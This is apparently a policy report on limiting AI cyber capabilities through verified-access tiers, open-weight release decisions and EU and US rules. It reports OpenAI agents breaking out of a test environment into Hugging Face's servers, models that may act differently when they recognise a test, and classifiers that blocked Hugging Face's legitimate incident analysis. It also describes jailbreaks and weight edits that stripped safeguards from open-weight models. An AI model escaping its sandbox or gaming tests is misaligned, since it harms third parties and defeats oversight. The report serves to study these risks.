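The third step is the hardest. A developer could train a separate model for each set of permissions, which would resist attack well because each model would lack the forbidden knowledge, but Wybitul considers dozens of versions impractical. Modules like GRAM's might do the same job within one model. An external classifier is closest to current practice, but it is often weaker than the model it monitors, which an attacker can exploit. Jailbreaks therefore still matter, because a sufficiently disguised request never triggers the identity check.

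Wybitul argues that a developer can introduce identity checks without making legitimate users worse off if it asks for them only where it would otherwise refuse a request. Those users can accept the refusal, as they do now, or prove who they are, and a basic identity check costs less than $2 per person. He adds that safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough. By the introduction's formula, the change is an improvement only if few malicious users pass them.

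Asking for verification where the model now answers freely burdens users. Wybitul estimates that a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, while one existing classifier system wrongly refuses about 0.5%. Nearly all of the burden would fall on biologists, so the average understates the effect on them. The proposal was purely conceptual in 2025, and Wybitul notes that nobody had tested any version of the third step for sorting answers by risk.

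### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI was already planning something similar for cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the company's models' scores on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. OpenAI warned that upcoming models might be able to help with complex intrusions, and said it was preparing a trusted access programme.

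The programme began on 5 February 2026 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives much the same reason as Wybitul and uses "find vulnerabilities in my code" as its example of an ambiguous request. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated process to get fewer refusals. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could apply for an invitation.

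In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers and gave users in the highest one access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with a lower threshold for helping with security work. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers within Daybreak, its wider security programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives a smaller group the specialised cyber models.

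| Level | Who qualifies | What OpenAI checks | What it allows | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Anyone | Nothing specific to security | General work, including programming and safer defensive tasks | Working exploits and other requests that the safeguards flag |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (February) | Individuals and teams doing defensive work | Identity and, later, a login that resists phishing | Code review, malware analysis, reverse engineering, patch testing | Credential theft, stealth, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems |
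| GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber (April and May) | Vetted security companies, researchers and organisations, including defenders of critical infrastructure | Further evidence that the user is a defender, with tighter account controls | Penetration testing, simulated attacks and proof that a flaw is exploitable | Uses outside the approved scope |
| Daybreak Blue (August) | Approved individuals and organisations doing authorised work | Identity, account security and a legal attestation | Finding flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response | Requests the model itself declines, such as penetration tests of live systems |
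| Daybreak Red (August) | Approved teams whose work includes advanced research or simulated attacks | The same checks as Blue, with a separate approval | Exploit development and advanced security testing | Uses outside the approved scope and, with GPT-6 Cyber, some high-risk activity |

OpenAI also monitors use at every level. The legal attestation is a formal statement by the customer, so for that requirement OpenAI relies on the customer's word and the threat of lost access or legal action.

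### One exploit request at three levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a request to exploit a flaw made public in December 2025. The flaw let attackers run their own commands on servers that used React Server Components, a popular tool for building websites. The user gives the model the public descriptions of the flaw and asks for a working exploit with instructions.

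When a user with default access asks GPT-5.5 to write an exploit, its safeguards may flag the chat and point the user to the trusted access programme. Otherwise the model declines to write the exploit and offers safer help, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions or rules for spotting attacks in a server's logs.

When a user with Trusted Access asks for an exploit, the model builds a small vulnerable server, writes code that attacks it, and documents both, so a defender can check whether a patch works. If the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live website, the model declines and suggests ways to check systems the user owns.

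GPT-5.5-Cyber accepts the second request as well. It writes a program that takes the website's address, looks for signs of the flaw, attempts the attack and records what the compromised machine returns. In OpenAI's example, the model ran the program only on a local test server.

For this kind of flaw, the restriction between the top two levels seems to add little protection, because the middle level already provides most of the dangerous knowledge. Someone who has the exploit from the middle level could probably adapt it to another server without the model's help. The refusal would still stop a beginner or slow down an attack on many targets.

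The user in the example names a website but offers no evidence of owning it or having permission to attack it. An identity check doesn't resolve this, because OpenAI can know that a customer works for a respected security company without knowing whether that company's client agreed to the test. OpenAI acknowledged in May that broader access would require more confidence about which systems users target and whether they have authorisation.

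### Models that refuse less

OpenAI says it trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive on security tasks. It did not intend the model to be significantly more skilled than GPT-5.5, and warned that it might not beat GPT-5.5 on every test. GPT-5.4-Cyber is harder to classify because OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as having both fewer restrictions and additional abilities, particularly in analysing compiled software without the source code, without separating their effects.

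OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a later internal test of how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model of the time, completed 1.5% of them with default access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and TechRadar said in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* that it could not verify them.

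The difference between 1.5% and 2.0% is the most informative result. OpenAI says Blue removes the external safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests, so Sol's own refusal training must account for nearly all the blocking in this test. That training is part of the weights and, as OpenAI uses it, does not change with the user's credentials. OpenAI trained a second model for the higher tier, which is a small-scale version of Wybitul's "separate models" option. The method in *Mark, Don't Erase*, where the server adds a marker that unlocks hazardous answers, might make the second model unnecessary.

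The test covers the kind of request that Red is meant for. Blue's score of 2.0% means that a researcher who needs exploits for advanced work gains almost nothing from Blue, though it may still be useful for reviewing code or analysing malware.

One of OpenAI's sample prompts shows how much Red allows. The user asks for a complete Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Testers can use such a program to show clients what an intruder could take, but it also lets thieves take over accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help, while GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol both with and without Blue.

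### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's tiers became more important with GPT-6 Astra, its next general-purpose model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed Astra in August because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, and began releasing it in September. Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber* explains that the company reserves this level for systems that can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws without human help. OpenAI had rated Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber one level lower, at High.

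OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions rather than withholding the whole model from the public. These restrictions apply even to approved defenders. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every task in RemoteExploitBench, one of OpenAI's tests.

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra further trained to find, exploit and help fix flaws. It completed 95% of the same tasks and also has a Critical rating. OpenAI released it first to selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest of the tier to follow. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), its safeguards include monitoring for actions the user has not authorised and checks that block high-risk help. Enter.co adds that the blocks apply particularly to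 critical infrastructure such as power stations and water systems.

Early results suggest that giving the right people access is very useful. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity, even though earlier AI models had already searched the code. The model proposed patches, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of the flaws. In the Linux kernel, it reproduced 1,724 flaws and wrote working exploits for 948, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. However, OpenAI chose the targets and reported the results, so these figures show what the model can do for skilled and honest users rather than what the average customer gets from it.

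### How much further cyber training adds

OpenAI's specialised models give a rough measure of how much cyber skill depends on specialised training. The gains OpenAI has published are smaller than a jump from mediocre to excellent at exploitation. If specialised training made that much difference to a general-purpose model, a developer could avoid much of the danger by leaving it out.

The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released in June, triggered 85.6% of the known flaws in CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws and build chains of exploits, beat Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of judging how severe new flaws are. It did worse than Sol at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes partly to its shorter reports. It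 also did worse on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when both models had 600.

ExploitGym allows a comparison across generations. All three scores come from OpenAI.

| Model | Type | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Sol with further cyber training | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Astra with further cyber training | 48.5% |

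Without the specialised training, Astra scored about 10 points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, the previous generation's specialist. Further cyber training added about 6 points. Astra's odds of success were about 1.6 times those of GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the further training multiplied them by about 1.3, as it did for GPT-5.5 on CyberGym. The effect of a new generation is probably larger than it appears in the table, because GPT-5.6-Cyber had scored higher than Sol.

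The security company Irregular also measured a large difference between the two general-purpose models. In its FrontierCyber test, models try to attack real, current products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the easy challenges rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra.

These results fit the first premise of the common-cause argument, that a general skill produces much of the dangerous ability. They are weaker evidence about what a developer could remove, because they measure what extra specialised training adds to a model that may already have had plenty. Astra presumably learned from published exploits, and its ordinary training may have included cyber tasks. In the introduction's additive model, OpenAI raised *h*, the specialised part, modestly, but the scores do not show how large *h* was to begin with. Anthropic came closer to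 testing this when it avoided cyber tasks in training Opus 5, but the comparison with Mythos 5 was unclear.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. If Astra refused some ExploitGym tasks and OpenAI counted them as failures, Astra's skill is closer to GPT-6 Cyber's than the scores imply. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber did better on most tasks even where Astra did not refuse. On a new test of attacks on websites, for instance, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws and Astra found 32%. The RemoteExploitBench result does not measure Astra's skill, because Astra did not attempt the tasks.

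OpenAI withholds only a small part of the cybersecurity skill by keeping GPT-6 Cyber from most users, because its general-purpose model, Astra, has the rest. Someone who got past Astra's refusals and classifiers would have a model that scores almost seven eighths as high as GPT-6 Cyber on ExploitGym. The tiers therefore depend on Astra's safeguards at least as much as on the vetting for Red.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest customers

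An attacker who cannot get approval can try to steal an approved user's account. OpenAI has gradually tightened its login rules. From June 2026, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use protection against phishing, and from September all individual Daybreak accounts had to use hardware security keys, which are physical devices that a thief cannot copy through phishing. Organisations in Trusted Access could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. OpenAI also requires GPT-6 Cyber customers by default to use lists of approved internet addresses, which presumably makes a stolen login harder to use from elsewhere.

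None of this stops an approved employee who misuses the model, or a criminal with a genuine passport and a plausible small security firm. The problem gets harder as more people are given access. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Suppose the number is 5,000 and attackers control one account in 1,000. Five attackers would then have defender access, and one of them might be enough for a serious attack. OpenAI could close their accounts, but only after noticing the misuse among thousands of legitimate users whose work looks very similar.

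How often this happens is unknown. OpenAI's announcements from February to August report how often its models comply and what flaws they find, but not the number of suspended accounts, rejected applicants or attacks that began inside a tier. Without these figures, an outsider cannot estimate *e*, the share of malicious users who get through, and so cannot tell whether the tiers do better than a blanket refusal.

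Verifying users also does not protect against a model that exceeds an honest user's instructions. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misaligned behaviour as well as misuse. OpenAI later built a test that included a tempting service outside the permitted scope. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber left the service alone in 94.49% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93%.

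The improvement is large but may not carry over fully to real work. GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, so the test probably resembled part of that training. Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's cyber preparedness, also told reporters that a model might recognise a test and behave differently (Enter.co).

### Who counts as a defender

OpenAI said in its April announcement that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company promises clear, objective criteria for access, such as identity checks, and wants to automate decisions so that small teams can qualify as well as large ones.

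The lower tier comes closer to this aim than the higher one. An automated identity check is objective, but it only shows who someone is, and many attackers have valid identity documents. To establish that someone is a defender, OpenAI has to use judgement about their employer, past work and intended uses. Daybreak Red needs a separate approval, and OpenAI chose which of its customers would get GPT-6 Cyber first, including Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Mozilla. Starting with a few well-known organisations is sensible for a model rated Critical, but it means that OpenAI centrally decides who gets to defend themselves with the best tool.

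This would be somewhat easier in biology, where Wybitul's highest tier could rely on existing certificates for handling dangerous pathogens. Software security has no equivalent licence that most practitioners hold, and many capable researchers work alone. Wybitul warns that some certificates are not available worldwide and suggests manual approval for legitimate researchers who cannot obtain them.

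Small defenders lose most from a slow or uncertain approval process, because they cannot easily show a record of security work and may not apply until they are under attack. Hugging Face, though not small, had a similar difficulty after the July break-in. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models misclassified the company's investigation as an attempted exploit and blocked it. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead. Prior approval under a programme like Daybreak might have prevented this, but few organisations arrange access to cyber models before they need it. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to bring these tools to defenders with few resources, including governments. This could help with the cost, but defenders would still need approval.

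Access control also reduces users' privacy. A system that ties each request to a real name lets the developer, or anyone who breaks into its records, see what a particular researcher was investigating. Wybitul recommends clear privacy rules and logging methods that reveal less about individuals. The problem is especially serious in security work, where a request may contain an unpatched flaw or a map of a client's network. Some customers therefore want "zero data retention", under which OpenAI keeps no record of their requests. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit this for its more permissive models, particularly when customers reach them through another company's platform, where OpenAI has less information about who is using the model and why. Customers can still keep their Daybreak data out of model training, but that does not prevent monitoring.

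Some security researchers told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Blue, the lower tier, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is strongest for tasks that those models can already do well. To address it, OpenAI would have to keep moving tasks from Red to Blue as open-weight models improve, and each move would give more people, with less vetting, access to help once reserved for Red.

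## Open-weight models, where the developer cannot control use

OpenAI's tiers work only because OpenAI runs the model, and some open-weight models are now good at cyberattacks too. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.3. When Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, it produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, did so in 56.

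### What publication removes and what it leaves

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer detect misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, choose who has access, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this loss permanent, because people can copy the weights and run them on private systems. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 in June and add a classifier, but Z.ai can do neither for copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

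Refusal training stays in the published weights but gives little protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic also edited the weights so that the model refused less often but could still do most of its normal work. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

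Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have reported similar results. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the offensive tasks that the security company Irregular gave it, although Z.ai had delayed the release by two weeks for extra safety testing. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

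Licence terms still apply after a developer publishes a model's weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence. Such terms can influence a company that has a reputation to protect and can be sued, but a criminal who runs the model privately can ignore them, and Moonshot would probably never find out.

Companies that host open-weight models have more control over their use than the developers do. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people pay a hosting service to run them, and the service can screen requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model can. However, an attacker needs only one service that doesn't screen requests, or can rent the hardware directly. The price is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek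 V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

The remaining technical option is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. The filtered models in Deep Ignorance resisted retraining for far longer than models with safeguards added afterwards. Evo 2's developers excluded many viruses from the training data before they published the model. Both restrictions can be overcome, but they remain in place when the developer loses control of the weights.

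### Releasing the ability or withholding the model

If the common-cause argument is right about a particular ability, even this option fails. Filtering would leave the general skill in place, and weakening that skill would sacrifice its benefits. The developer must then either release the dangerous ability along with the useful one or withhold the model.

Publishing the weights lets in every legitimate and malicious user, so *a* and *e* in the introduction's formula, *av* − *ed*, both become 1 and the value of access is

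*v* − *d*

With the invented values *v* = 100 and *d* = 1,000, a verification scheme was worth 40, while publishing the model is worth −900 and withholding it is worth 0. The fourth premise, that whether an answer is harmful depends on who asks, is a good argument for access tiers on a closed model. Nobody can check who is asking an open-weight model, so in that case the premise is a reason for caution.

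Both values are smaller if people can already download a similar model, because a new release then adds little for anyone. For example, Kimi K2.7 could already identify the flaws that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find. A developer can also release a model whose general skill is still too low to be dangerous, which is roughly what OpenAI did in 2025.

### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

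OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the training data, and then tried to find out what an attacker could do with the published weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles using a programming agent's tools.

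The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the High risk level in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already download, and found that another open-weight model scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models, and say the results contributed to the decision to release it.

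This is a much better test than checking whether the finished model refuses harmful requests, because it assumes that an attacker will remove the refusals. OpenAI also used its own training systems, which are better than most attackers could obtain. But the result only shows what those methods could achieve in 2025, and OpenAI cannot recall the model if someone later finds a better way to retrain it.

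It is hard to tell how much the data filter contributed. The retrained model could look up biology on the web, and gpt-oss differs from o3 in much more than its training data. It is also weaker in general, and being well behind the frontier may have done more than anything else to make it safe. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss, scores 150.

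Comparing a release with existing open-weight models also has a drawback. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, every release passes, but ten releases in a row could add up to a large increase in danger.

### How far open-weight models lag

Developers of closed models often justify access restrictions as giving defenders a head start, which lasts until an open-weight model catches up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better. By this estimate, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months.

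That standard is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if its score is plausibly as high. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months. Epoch AI also warns that its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise for the public ones, and companies sometimes keep their best closed models out of public testing. The index measures general ability, so it is only indirect evidence about hacking.

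In July, AISI measured cyber skill directly by giving models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and running them on simulated company networks. More recent estimates cover GLM-5.3. The Straits Times reports one from NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives another, using an index that Epoch AI built from cyber benchmarks.

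| Estimate by | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months (6 by the stricter standard) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tests | About 4 months |
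| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skill seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability had instead widened, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used fewer networks and they had no active defenders. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

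AISI's estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought an unusually fast rise in cyber skill. AISI therefore did not claim that open-weight models would match that rise as quickly. Kimi K3's results in the July tests initially suggested they might not. It gained full code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. Only a few weeks later, GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits.

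The estimate also depends on what counts as catching up. A little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the 32-step simulated attack "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 finished it in 1 of 10 attempts. But on average Kimi K3 reached step 17, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then more than five months old. For a defender who fears a single successful intrusion, the one success matters more than the average.

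### The time a restriction buys

Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate during the head start and each fix takes a fixed time to write and distribute. The flaws they fix in time are those they find early enough, so

useful search time = lag − time to fix

If a fix takes three months, roughly the usual 90-day period, a four-month lag leaves defenders one month of useful searching, and a seven-month lag leaves four. The high estimate in the table therefore gives defenders four times as much searching time as the low one, although the lag is less than twice as long. Patching one month faster adds as much searching time as a lag one month longer.

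Project Glasswing's early figures suggest that many fixes would be late. In the first six and a half weeks, maintainers patched about 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported. At that pace, they would have patched about 38% after four months and two thirds after seven, though the early count probably understates their speed.

The head start also has to be long enough to write and deliver the patch, because open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they send users the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could reliably exploit this delay in recent releases of Firefox. A project that publishes many fixes at once may give attackers more to work with until its users update.

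Some evidence suggests that defenders use the time well. *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, summarizes a paper on 13 large US companies with early access to Mythos Preview. The companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than predicted from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, and about 40% more than predicted from a comparison with 26 large firms outside China, which are probably more similar to them. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may have been unusually ready to use the model.

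Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, even though no attack route had been planted for them to find. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would bring an open-weight model of similar skill between January and April 2027. The test is a good guide to what such a model would offer because AISI switched off the safeguards on OpenAI's models. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to what OpenAI's ordinary customers can do. The network also had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

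People disagree about how much harm follows when a head start ends. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he had found little public evidence of much change. A wave of critical flaws and reported break-ins followed in October. He still largely holds his view, but he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

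Lambert's best argument is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use a browser flaw, for instance, a criminal must also get victims to visit a prepared website. The October disclosures are hard to interpret, because a sharp rise in newly published flaws could mean defenders are finding more of them. A few months without a disaster is also weak evidence about rare but severe attacks.

### Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model

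The clearest example of the benefits comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then wanted AI models to help them make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions.

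Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the analysis required sending large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked much of it. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own servers, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open-source models when OpenAI's staff contacted it.

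The attackers did not face this problem because OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards in an internal test. Hugging Face calls this an asymmetry and advises defenders to choose and test, before an attack happens, a model they can run themselves. Running the model privately also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company, which even an approved account in one of OpenAI's access tiers would not have done. Hugging Face adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

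More accurate classifiers might have prevented the refusals. Anthropic's list of cyber uses, published the same month, includes malware analysis among the benign uses that Fable 5 should allow, and reading an attacker's logs is similar work. Hugging Face also had the hardware and expertise to run a large model at short notice, which most small organisations lack.

GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face to investigate the attack, although it was four to seven months behind the best closed models. The case is therefore a strong argument for having open-weight models of about that level. It is a much weaker argument for publishing a model that can take over a well-protected network, because the investigation did not require that ability.

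## Where laws and safety frameworks place the restriction

The law and a developer's own safety policy help determine whether the developer may publish a model like GLM-5.3, or even sell access to it. These rules could require that the model lack a dangerous ability, that the developer manage the risk, or that only certain people use the model.

None of the following policies requires a model to lack a dangerous ability. In the EU, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). California has a law on frontier developers, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have their own frameworks.

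| Instrument | Force | What it requires | When it begins to apply | Does removing the ability help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Keep the risk acceptable | During development, with a full assessment before release | Yes, as one way to lower the risk |
| US executive order | Voluntary for developers | Nothing, but it offers early government testing and help in choosing the first users | While the model is under development | A model without advanced cyber skill falls outside it |
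| California's law | Binding | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Before release or extensive internal use | It depends on the developer's framework |
| Company frameworks | Self-imposed | Add safeguards once an ability crosses a threshold | When tests show the crossing | Yes, because the model may stay below the threshold |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" of the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies may do this by following the Code of Practice or in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In a statement on the same site, the drafters explain that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

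Companies that sign the Code must consider four risks in every case, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The definitions of both cover "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which is close to what developers call uplift.

Under the central rule, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each signatory writes its own criteria but must base them on measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory can therefore release a model that writes excellent exploits if it can justify the claim that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

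The duty begins well before release. Signatories run lighter tests at points they choose during development, such as after a certain amount of training, and a full assessment at least before they put the model on the market. If the risk is too high, they must reduce it and assess the model again before going ahead.

Samwald and colleagues give eight examples of safety mitigations without ranking them. The list includes filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, but it does not name unlearning. The example for data filtering is removing data that might teach a model bad tendencies, such as giving an unfaithful account of its own reasoning, rather than removing weapons knowledge. Filtering has worked less well on tendencies than on knowledge, as the experiments with toxic language showed.

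The Code treats disentangling harmful capabilities from beneficial ones only as a research aim. Its opening principles encourage methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledge that these methods take more technical effort than blunter ones.

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, given how the company distributes the model. Classifiers and vetting might meet this standard for a model on the company's own servers, but not for one with published weights. A company whose model would be too dangerous without safeguards would therefore have to keep the weights private or use safeguards that survive retraining, such as data filtering. The Code does not state this conclusion, but it seems to follow from the robustness rule, and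 it is the closest the Code comes to requiring that a model lack a capability.

The Code also requires companies to protect their models' weights from theft, but exempts any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. The exemption makes sense for a single model, since a thief could download something better. But each stronger open-weight release can end the duty to protect many weaker closed models.

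### The Commission's powers

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

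On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could work for a model on a company's servers, as the suspension of Fable 5 suggests, but not for open weights.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Those summaries are mainly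 meant to help copyright holders, so they are unlikely to show whether a company filtered out virology papers. But the requests show that the office can ask about training as well as deployment.

### The US executive order and state law

The executive order defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities alone. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before other trusted partners get the model. The government and the developer can then choose those partners together. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days before release.

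This restriction applies to users and is only temporary. The order sets no minimum period for the partners' exclusive access to the model. It also bars reading its section on frontier models as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, to block foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

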